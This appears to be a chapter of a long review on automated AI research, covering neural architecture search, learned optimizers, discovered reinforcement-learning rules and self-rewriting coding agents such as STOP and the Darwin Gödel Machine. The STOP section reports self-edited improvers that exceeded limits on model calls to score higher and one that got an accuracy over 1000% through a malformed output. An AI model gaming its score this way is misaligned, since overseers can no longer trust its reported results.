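Longer training has its own limit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on reinforcement fine-tuning. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve in the compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

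R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

If B is 1, a model that has made half of its total gain reaches two-thirds after one doubling of compute, four-fifths after two and eight-ninths after three. These doublings add about 17%, 13% and 9% of the total gain, and each takes twice as much additional compute as the one before. The curve is regular enough that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues could predict the outcome of a run of 100,000 processor-hours from its early part.

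The training recipe sets the ceiling on performance, so changing the recipe can raise it but adding compute can't. Some recipes that looked better in small experiments turned out to have a lower ceiling. Many of the design choices that researchers argue about, such as how to normalize the rewards or order the problems, mostly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling and barely changed how high the ceiling was.

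## Whether architecture search outdid human designers

If the training recipe limits how good a model can get, improving the recipe can help more than training further with the old one. The recipe includes the network's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, what each layer computes and which layers feed into which. AlphaGo Zero gained more than 600 Elo points just from switching to a newer type of network, but people had designed that network. Architecture search is an attempt to automate the design work.

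*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider, the search method picks which designs to try, and the evaluation method scores each one, in the simplest case by training it fully and testing it on new data. People usually build all three. Improving any of them leads to better networks, so a good result doesn't show that the search method caused it.

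### The search that started the field

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes a design as a string of choices. For each layer of an image network it picks the size and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image) and which earlier layers to take input from. A program then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of object, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R rises with that accuracy, and reinforcement learning moves the controller's weights in the direction

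(R − b) · ∇ log P(design),

where b is a running average of earlier results and ∇ log P(design) is the change that would make this design more likely. As in GRPO, designs that beat the average become more likely and the rest less likely.

Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, puts the time at three to four weeks, or roughly 20,000 GPU-days. The best design misclassified 4.47% of the test images. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, and the error fell to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, the best hand-made network, had errors of 3.74% and 3.46%. The search therefore roughly matched human designers, after people had widened the network it found and decided where two of its layers should go.

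They also had the controller design a recurrent cell, the unit that some language networks apply to each word in turn. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, and the previous best was 66.0. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. The controller also found better cells than random search did. But the lead over human designs was short-lived. In Li and Talwalkar's list of results, the LSTM, a cell designed by hand in 1997, reaches 57.3 with fewer than half as many weights, thanks to a better method of preventing overfitting.

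### Cheaper searches, noisier scores

Nearly all of the computation went into training thousands of networks from scratch, each to get a single score. Two later methods, ENAS and DARTS, avoid this by training one large network that contains every candidate design, so that the candidates share weights. ENAS scores a candidate by switching on only the connections it uses, with their existing weights. DARTS runs all the possible operations at each connection at once, learns by gradient descent how much importance to give each, and keeps the most important ones at the end.

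The published search time fell to half a GPU-day for ENAS, with 2.89% error on CIFAR-10, and to five GPU-days for DARTS, with 2.76% error. Both searches took thousands of times fewer GPU-days than Zoph and Le's, though the processors were not the same.

Reducing the compute used to score each design made the scores less reliable. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the design from each run from scratch. The fourth design was the best of the four after 100 passes through the data, but the worst after 600. Scores from shared weights are noisier still. Search results also depend on the random starting point, so researchers have to run a search several times and pick the best result. Reported compute figures often leave out these repeated runs. When DARTS's developers reran ENAS, they used eight times the compute reported for its search to find a comparable network.

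### Replacing the search with chance

Li and Talwalkar tested the search method by replacing it with random choice, while keeping DARTS's search space and about the same budget. In their first control, they trained random designs briefly, then trained the best quarter four times as much, and repeated the process. In their second, they trained shared weights on randomly chosen designs, used those weights to score thousands more, and trained the highest-scoring one from scratch.

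| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

(The image error for ENAS is for its best network, and the others are averages over ten training runs.)

Earlier papers also included random baselines, but very weak ones. The ENAS paper tried one random design, and the DARTS paper tried 8 for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar's first control tried more than 300 for text and more than 700 for images.

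Random search with shared weights beat DARTS on text, but not by enough to rule out luck, and it scored 56.5 with different random seeds. On images, DARTS kept a small lead, and six runs of the random search gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. Li and Talwalkar had also adjusted the random search's settings several times. Their results therefore show that most of the apparent advantage of clever search methods had come from comparison with too little random search, not that those methods are useless. The published claims also couldn't be checked exactly, because none of twelve papers on new search methods at the leading conferences since 2018 supplied everything needed to reproduce its results.

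A random search still tries many designs and keeps the best. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, took away even that. For each of eight search methods and five image datasets, they drew eight designs at random from the method's own search space and trained them with the method's own recipe. They then ran the search eight times and compared the average accuracies:

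relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of found designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs.

In 13 of the 40 comparisons the result was negative, meaning the search did worse than picking designs at random. The results ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%, and only one method, PDARTS, beat random selection on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10 the largest gain was 0.69 percentage points.

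The training recipe made a much bigger difference than the choice of design. Yang and colleagues trained random designs from the DARTS space with recipes ranging from a plain one to one with every current trick, such as longer training, wider layers and altered copies of the images. The full recipe raised accuracy by more than three percentage points over the plain one. With it, the best of eight random designs reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time.

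Random designs did so well because people had already taken the bad ones out of the search space. The DARTS space fixes the overall layout as a stack of repeated blocks, and the search only fills in the blocks. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from this space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Even when they swapped in a deliberately poor set of operations, the average fell by just 0.18 points. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives the more general reason that performance often depends on only a few of the choices, and random sampling covers those well.

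Differences in accuracy look small this close to 100%. The best of the 214 designs made 18% fewer errors than the average one, which would matter in practice. But some of that lead was luck, because retraining the same design with another random seed could change its accuracy by up to 0.39 points.

Zoph and Le's controller did beat random search, perhaps because their search space was less refined and left more room for improvement. In later, more refined spaces, people produced most of the improvement by designing the space and the training recipe.

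### Starting from the Transformer

The best-known successes of architecture search also combine parts found by search with parts designed by people. EfficientNet, a family of image networks that Google researchers published in 2019, was very accurate for its size. A search found the smallest network in the family, and the researchers scaled it up with a rule they had devised to make the others. The searches that produced the Evolved Transformer (2019) and Primer (2021), also from Google, started from the transformer, a human design, and improved on it.

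Primer is the better evidence for search, because its gains carried over to models much larger than those in the search. With 1.9 billion weights, it matched an ordinary transformer using about a third of the training compute. Most of the gain came from two simple changes: squaring the output of one function and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. An automatic search therefore found a better way of learning, by the standard of the same start and the same budget.

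People designed the transformer in 2017, and it still underlies most large language models. Zoph and Le's search for a language network, published months earlier, could not have found the transformer with any amount of computation, because it considered only recurrent cells. AutoML-Zero later dropped this kind of restriction by building programs from basic mathematical operations, but searching such an open space takes an enormous amount of computation.

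### Language models as designers

A language model can write a new kind of layer as code, so nobody has to list the options in advance. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that propose a design, code it, train it and write down lessons for the next attempt. The agents worked on linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length.

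ASI-Arch trained 1,773 networks of 20 million weights each. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of the best up to 340 million weights, where 105 beat the existing designs, and trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet, the human design the search started from, and 51.38% for Mamba2, another human design. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours (830 GPU-days).

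The paper's original title called this an "AlphaGo moment", and its abstract announced artificial superintelligence for AI research. Some readers thought this absurdly boastful. Others asked whether picking winners from so many candidates on the same benchmarks had fitted the designs to those benchmarks. The revised paper drops the boast and reports that the five designs led DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and 0.29 on new ones. The smaller lead may be a sign of overfitting, or the new benchmarks may just suit DeltaNet. Mamba2, which the agents did not design, also lost ground on them, going from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet to 0.13 behind.

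A more serious problem is that all the models trained on the same amount of text rather than for the same computing time. The five designs processed 18% to 32% less text per second than DeltaNet and used much more memory. Given the same computing time as those designs, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, and their lead of about one point might have shrunk or disappeared.

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, a general system for evolving code, and ASI-Arch did better with the same number of attempts. But a language model proposes the changes in both systems, so this comparison can't show whether its choices are better than random ones. In an experiment in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026), random choices did better. When a language model decided which module of a network to replace and which of eight randomly drawn modules to put there, the search reached an accuracy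 of 29.98%. When both decisions were random, it reached 35.58%, although the language model still filled in the new module's settings. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) similarly found that simple methods were competitive with elaborate systems in several domains, and warned that the benefit of knowledge built into the setup can be mistaken for the benefit of a better search.

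*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) applied the controls most thoroughly. Its system, AgentNAS, has a language model propose up to 160 designs, divide the best one into slots and write several alternatives for each slot. A conventional search then tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives. AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of 17 tasks.

In the last stage, random search did as well as an evolutionary method, with each winning three of six tasks, which is broadly consistent with Li and Talwalkar's findings. The search space mattered far more than the search method. On CIFARTile, a task made from tiled photographs, random search had an error of 11.28% after trying 160 designs in the language model's space, but 69.10% after 1,000 designs in einspace, a very broad space defined by people.

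Jeong and colleagues also separated the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipe. When the language model could tune only the recipe for its first design, the error on CIFARTile fell from 69.64% to 57.23%. When it could also change the architecture, the error fell to 11.20%. Architecture search did better than tuning the recipe alone on five of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues had found that the recipe mattered more than the architecture, probably because the DARTS space contained no bad designs for a search to improve on.

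In earlier searches, people's main contribution was the search space. A language model can now write one, at least for networks small enough to train on a single modest GPU. Weaker models sometimes failed at this and filled the slots with defective components, so this part of the improver may get better as language models do.

### A machine design at equal compute

In October 2026, Liu, An and colleagues reported a fairer test of a machine-made design in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Sixteen agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each briefed in a different scientific field, had 80 turns to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. Every candidate was trained with the same amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation to process the same amount of text was trained on less text.

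The agents searched using models with 150 million weights. In a model with 1.3 billion, their best design still beat the original in every category. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.05 to 15.74, and accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 52.65% to 54.53%. But its lead in finding a fact planted in a long text shrank from 4.0 points in the small model to 0.4 in the large one.

Liu, An and colleagues also varied the team of agents while keeping the model and the number of turns the same. On their combined score, where the original design scores zero, the full team reached 1.04. A team without special briefings reached 0.54, and one whose agents lost their private notes between turns reached 0.56. This comes close to comparing improvers at a matched budget, but people devised the better organization, and one run of each team is weak evidence. None of these comparisons replaced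 the agents' ideas with random changes, so the value of the ideas themselves remains uncertain.

### From one search to the next

Wu, Xu and colleagues note in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that finding better networks, however many, is not by itself recursive improvement. For the gains to compound, a design from one search would have to improve the next search.

Zoph and Le's controller was itself an LSTM, and it designed a cell that beat the LSTM at predicting text. They put the new cell into Google's translation system, where it helped a little, but they left the LSTM in the controller. Running the search once with each cell would have tested whether the new cell also made the controller better at designing cells.

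Recent searches are further from improving the models that run them. The models that ASI-Arch and the GPT-6 Astra team designed are far too small to do research on architectures. The new designs would improve later searches only if a laboratory used them to build successors to the models that did the designing.

Knowledge from a search may be easier to reuse than the networks it finds. Xu and colleagues had ASI-Arch turn the common features of its 105 best designs into rules and apply them to three other families of network. One family gained 2.05 points over its unmodified networks, and the others gained 0.35 and 0.14. To show that the rules had improved the search itself, Xu and colleagues would have needed to compare it with a search that didn't use the rules.

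There is also little sign that ASI-Arch got better at searching as it accumulated lessons. The number of designs that beat the existing ones rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. Because the standard to beat stayed the same, a search that was improving should have succeeded more and more often.

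## Whether learned learning rules outdo hand-written ones

Architecture search changes a network's structure but usually not how it learns. Meta-learning uses an outer loop to improve how an inner loop learns. A machine that finds a better learning rule than people can write has improved the process of learning, and could in principle use that rule to search for the next one.

In his 1987 diploma thesis, Schmidhuber proposed evolving some programs to solve problems, others to mutate and recombine the first, and so on upwards. Computers at the time could do little with the idea. In 2001 Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used just two levels. They used gradient descent to train an LSTM on long sequences of examples from unknown mathematical functions, giving it at each step a new input and the right answer to the previous one. After they froze the weights, the network could still learn new functions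 of the same family, because it kept what it had worked out in its short-term memory. Gradient descent, a hand-written learning rule, had produced a different rule that learned faster, though only on a narrow kind of task.

### A learned starting point

MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine published in 2017, keeps gradient descent as the inner loop and learns where it should start. From starting weights θ, the inner loop takes one step (or a few) on each task i:

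θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on that task and α is the step size. The outer loop then chooses θ to minimize the total loss after those steps:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

Suppose a network has a single weight θ, and its loss is θ² on task A and 4(θ − 10)² on task B. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would settle at θ = 8, where the total loss is 80. From there, one inner step on each task separately, with α = 0.1, moves θ to 6.4 for task A and 9.6 for task B, which reduces the total loss to 41.6.

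The outer loop computes how that total changes with the starting point. A small change in the start changes the result on A by 0.8 times as much, but the result on B by only 0.2 times as much, because B's steep loss pulls the weight most of the way to 10 from any start. After the inner step, the slopes of the two losses are 12.8 and −3.2, so the outer gradient is 0.8 × 12.8 − 0.2 × 3.2 = 9.6. An outer step of size 0.1 moves the start from 8 to 7.04. Further steps take it to 2, where the total loss is 260 before the inner step and 12.8 after it.

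In this example the network does learn faster from its new start. But when Raghu and colleagues (2020) tested MAML on real networks, they found that most of the gain came from visual features that the network had learned in the outer loop and reused without change. They used a standard task in which a network must tell apart five new classes of object after seeing one labelled photo of each. MAML got 46.9% right when the inner loop could adjust every layer, and 46.3% when it could adjust only the last. With five photos per class, the scores were 63.1% and 61.0%.

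So MAML mostly gave the network useful knowledge, which belongs to θ in the terms used here, and improved the procedure much less. Its result also could not have helped with the next search, because a good starting point for recognizing photographs is no use for running MAML's outer loop, which stayed ordinary gradient descent.

### A learning algorithm in a network's memory

RL² applies Hochreiter's approach to reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network each new observation together with its previous action and the reward that followed. They cleared the network's memory when the task changed but kept it from one attempt at a task to the next. The outer loop rewarded the network for its total score over all attempts, which encouraged it to explore early and use the findings later without a hand-written rule for exploring.

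One test used rows of slot machines with unknown odds. The network came close to algorithms that mathematicians had designed for this problem, but with 50 machines and 500 pulls it clearly fell behind the best of them, the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the original. The network could therefore carry out the better algorithm, but the hand-written learning rule in the outer loop had failed to find it. A better outer loop would probably have produced a better inner one. But the network had learned to play slot machines, so it could not take over training networks.

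### Optimizers that are themselves networks

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, so one that works on any network could also help train its own successor. The usual hand-written optimizers are Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradients by their typical size, and AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-written update formula with a small LSTM that takes a weight's gradient as input and outputs the change to make to that weight. The same LSTM serves every weight, with a separate memory for each, so it can train networks of different sizes. It beat Adam on the kinds of task it had trained on. But it stopped working when the researchers changed the function that each unit in the network being trained applies to its input, while Adam still works well after the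 same change.

Training such an optimizer takes a lot of computation because each step of its training requires training another network. Researchers need to know how a small change to the optimizer would affect that network's loss after thousands of updates, each of which builds on the last. The exact calculation multiplies one factor per update. If every factor is 1.1, the product after 100 updates is nearly 14,000, and if every factor is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. Researchers can cut the run into short pieces instead, but this favours optimizers that make quick gains early and do badly later. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) combined two ways of estimating the gradient to get around both problems, and its optimizer trained small image networks faster than Adam in wall-clock time. But *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) reported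 that learned optimizers still tended to diverge when they ran for more steps than in their own training.

### VeLO

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) responded with scale in *VeLO*, training an optimizer on a huge variety of small machine-learning tasks. This took 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. To avoid the long product of factors, they made random changes to the optimizer, trained networks to completion with the changed versions, and compared the final losses.

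VeLO needs no tuning, though the user must specify how many steps the run will last. On each of 83 test tasks, it reached the same loss in fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate (the setting for the size of each update). On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even though NAdamW's settings were chosen from a thousand tried on each task. The tasks were small and resembled those VeLO was trained on.

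VeLO did worse than hand-written optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. A language model with 8 billion weights trained unstably with VeLO and did worse than with an untuned hand-written optimizer, even though the VeLO run used four times as much text per step. VeLO also got worse as runs approached 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs it was trained on. On one chemistry task, it did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000, but a 200,000-step run gave a worse result than shorter runs. On a reinforcement-learning task with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned only to stand still in one version of the training.

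In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks from an industry benchmark. They compared it with five hand-written optimizers at default settings and scored each on how quickly it reached a target, with a score of 1 meaning that it was the fastest on every task.

| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
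|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

VeLO's outer loop had selected it for lowering the training loss, but it did much worse at this than untuned Adam. It did much better on validation data, which the network had not trained on. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this was partly accidental, because overfitting hurts results on several of the tasks, so an optimizer that fits the training data less well can score higher. VeLO's results also depended heavily on the number of steps that the user enters. With the full number, it missed the training target on one task and reached it on another, and with 75% of that number, it reached the first target and missed the second.

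The rankings depend heavily on the set-up. VeLO's developers had reported that it lost to tuned Adam on only one of six tasks from the same benchmark, a graph network for molecules. In Rezk and colleagues' test, that was the only task where VeLO reached the lowest training loss. Still, VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to train, which only a large and dependable advantage would justify, and it did not have one.

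### Optimizers that train optimizers

A learned optimizer is a network, so another learned optimizer can train it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reported training one this way from scratch. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) removed the hand-written optimizer altogether, starting with a population of random optimizers that trained one another while a selection procedure favoured the better ones. They improved slowly at first, then faster and faster, because each gain also made them better at training themselves.

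In this case, a learned rule did help find the next one, and improvement sped up. But the optimizers started out almost useless, so they could improve a lot just by catching up with what people already know how to do. The feedback would matter more if it continued beyond the best hand-written rules.

Metz and colleagues at Google had VeLO, a learned optimizer, train a new copy of itself on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but the run diverged after 500 steps. VeLO successfully trained an older, simpler kind of learned optimizer, which kept improving and matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were not yet feasible.

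Their explanation was that training an optimizer is too unlike VeLO's other tasks. The gradients in that task are very noisy, for instance, and in a smaller experiment VeLO became more stable when larger batches reduced the noise. Other learned rules are likely to have the same difficulty. A rule that works well on image classifiers helps the outer loop only if it also works on the outer loop's own unusual learning problem.

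### Searching for rules as programs

A network that acts as a learning rule is hard to understand, so other researchers search for rules in the form of short programs, which people can read and correct. AutoML-Zero (Real and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs, copied the better ones, changed the copies at random and dropped the oldest programs. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then some refinements, such as averaging the weights over time. On a set of easy image tasks, its best program got 84.1% right, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-made network, but it was still well behind the methods of 2020.

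Many of the same researchers then looked for an optimizer, and this time they started from AdamW. Chen and colleagues published the result, Lion, in 2023. Its step, with g for the current gradient, m for a running average of past ones and η for the learning rate, is:

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the shrinkage λθ. With the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the newest gradient has a weight of 10% in choosing the direction but only 1% in the stored running average. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two. The search produced a longer program, and the researchers shaped the final formula by deleting the parts that made little difference.

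Chen and colleagues reported that Lion brought large gains on image models, including up to five times less computation for one kind of training. The gains on language models were smaller and mostly disappeared when others carefully tuned the optimizers Lion was compared with. Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared Lion with Adam and several other optimizers on language models and found that all but plain gradient descent did about equally well. Kaiyue Wen and colleagues (2025) tested ten optimizers, tuning each separately, and Lion was again close to AdamW.

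Using Lion would not have improved the search that found it, because that search made random edits to programs and kept those that scored well. A later search could have started from Lion instead of AdamW, which would have given it a better starting point but left the search method unchanged.

### Muon, and learned optimizers that borrow from it

The optimizer that did displace AdamW in some large training runs came from people. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed Muon in 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Most of a network's weights form matrices, and Adam treats each entry separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It takes the running average of the gradients, M, and breaks it down into U S Vᵀ, where S holds the strength of the update in each direction. It then drops S and uses U Vᵀ, which has equal strength in every direction, so rare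 but useful directions are no longer drowned out. (In practice, a few matrix multiplications give a good approximation.)

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Muon has fared better than Lion in tuned comparisons, but these also show a smaller advantage over AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that Muon and similar optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

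The newest learned optimizers build on Muon. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes one that was trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of 8-by-8-pixel images, yet trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights stably and did better than AdamW. Celo2 learns only the direction of each update, then applies Muon's matrix step to it and leaves the step size to the user.

Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon, on a 124-million-weight language model, with a version of Celo2 that differed only in feeding the matrix step the output of a learned network instead of Muon's running average. The final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for Celo2, so the learned part made almost no difference. Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam.

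Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, got better results by improving the outer loop. They often restarted training from a late point in an earlier run, where learned optimizers tend to fail, and used AdamW or Muon as a teacher whose influence gradually faded. On a large image task, this raised the accuracy achieved with one simple learned optimizer from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Their best optimizer, a retrained Celo2, also beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion.

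Another learned optimizer, from *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), beat Adam on a small vision transformer after only 0.87 GPU-hours of training. Tuning AdamW for that task took 8.6 times as long as training the learned optimizer. Learned optimizers may therefore be worth using where avoiding tuning matters more than a small loss of quality, but in large training runs even a small loss matters.

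The biggest advance since VeLO has been in the procedure for finding optimizers, which people cut from 4,000 TPU-months to a few GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues still ran their outer loop on AdamW, even though the optimizer it produced beat AdamW in all their tests. Using the new optimizer in that loop to train another would have directly tested whether the gain carries over to training optimizers.

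### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Machines have done better at finding rules for reinforcement learning. Most hand-written rules have an agent predict how much reward to expect and adjust its behaviour when the prediction is wrong. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* used the outer loop to find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The resulting rule was learned in simple environments such as grid worlds, but still worked to some extent on Atari games.

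*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version from Google DeepMind, published in Nature. Each agent outputs probabilities for its actions, along with extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for both the actions and the predictions. The agent adjusts its weights towards those targets. The outer loop follows the effect of the targets through the agents' updates and changes the meta-network so that agents earn more reward. The meta-network starts out random, so its targets aren't useful at first. By the end, the agents' extra predictions anticipated events such as large rewards.

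The first rule, Disco57, was learned from 57 Atari games. In the Nature paper, its typical score on those games was 13.9 times the gap between random play and a human player, higher than for any existing rule, including that of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games, which is stronger evidence because the outer loop had used the Atari games but not these. Oh and colleagues then added ProcGen and 30 three-dimensional environments to the training set. This more varied set produced a stronger rule, Disco103, which did better still on games outside it, such as the survival game Crafter.

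Finding Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores 60 hours, according to Gaspard (2026, *GREMLIN*). That is about 170 core-months, a small fraction of the compute used for VeLO. Disco103 may have brought more improvement per unit of compute partly because reinforcement learning had more room for improvement. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*) note that researchers often adapt methods from other kinds of learning for reinforcement learning, although these methods don't suit it well.

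Outside tests have had more mixed results. Gaspard compared Disco103 with DQN, a hand-written rule from DeepMind's early work on Atari, on six tasks with small networks and short training. DQN scored higher on four, and Disco103 on two. Haomin Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, likewise found that each rule won on some simple tasks. When the effects of the agent's actions were suddenly reversed, DQN did slightly better than Disco103 if both had equal stores of past experience. With a larger store, DQN recovered more slowly than Disco103 because it was still learning from outdated experience. These tests show that Disco103 is not better everywhere, but they don't undermine its results on Atari and ProcGen, because the tasks are far smaller than the ones it was developed on.

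Luo also found that Disco103 adapts during an agent's training. The meta-network's weights stay fixed, but it has a memory that lasts through the whole training. In a simple game called Catch, agents learned well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo kept erasing the memory, they no longer learned well with rewards below the normal size. So the discovered rule learns something about how to train the current agent, but loses it when the next agent starts.

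People still supply the environments, so Gaspard tested whether random ones could replace them. He trained a meta-network from scratch on sixteen games made from random neural networks and selected for being learnable. Agents using the trained meta-network learned something on all 26 games tested, but they did worse than DQN on most of them, including all six that people had designed. Gaspard used far less training than DeepMind had, so it is unclear whether the random games or the smaller amount of training limited the results.

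DeepMind's outer loop also did reinforcement learning, using a hand-written method, actor-critic, to adjust the meta-network so that the agents' rewards increased. Disco57 could not simply have replaced actor-critic there, because it is a rule for training agents to choose actions in a game, not for adjusting the meta-network's weights. The search for Disco103 produced a better rule by using more environments and more computing power, without using Disco57.

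## Whether agents that rewrite agents get better at rewriting

Programs that edit code are better placed than Disco57 to help produce their own successors, because they are code themselves and their developers can set them to work on their own source. Since 2023 researchers have built such programs around language models. Their edits change the harness, the code that manages a model's prompts, tools, memory and search. The language model itself has stayed frozen in all the best-known systems, so their gains come from making better use of the same model.

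### A program that improves programs

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program called the seed improver. Its input is another program and a way of scoring it. It asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. An improver I therefore turns a solution s into

s′ = I(u, s, L),

where u is the score and L the language model. They rated an improver by û, the average score of the programs it produced. The improver is a program too, so they could apply it to itself, with û as the score to raise:

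Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

GPT-4 could rewrite any part of the improver. People chose the model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds, and these did not change.

The training task uses strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string by whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. A program has to label new strings, even though some of the labels it is given are wrong. Averaged over five runs, the improvers got better in the first three rounds. In its rewrites, GPT-4 mostly borrowed standard search methods, such as keeping several of the best attempts and building on each.

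Zelikman and colleagues then compared one of the better improvers, after four rounds, with the seed on five new tasks, and it did better on all five. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, the seed's programs scored 21.2% and the rewritten improver's scored 75.1%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, the difference was much smaller, 20.6% against 22.1%. This is close to a swap test, since both improvers worked on the same starting programs with the same model. But it measures skill at improving short algorithms, and Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at such tasks without getting better at improving itself.

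With a weaker model, the same loop made results worse on average. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4 (65% against 61%), but its average then fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. One method it proposed, replacing bits of a program's text at random, did little damage to a short solution but a lot to the longer improver. Whether self-editing helped therefore depended on the model, which the loop could not change.

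STOP also had EURISKO's scoring problem. When nothing enforced the limits on how often an improver could call the model, versions that exceeded them scored better, so the loop kept them. Another version returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape and received an accuracy score of over 1000%.

### Coding agents that edit themselves

STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that repair real software. The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. A model analysed the tasks the parent had failed and proposed one improvement, which the parent then made to its own code. The resulting child joined the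 archive if it could still edit code.

The agents can change their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive, the choice of parents, the prompt that turns failures into proposals, or the tests.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects, and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed.

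| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best scorer so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

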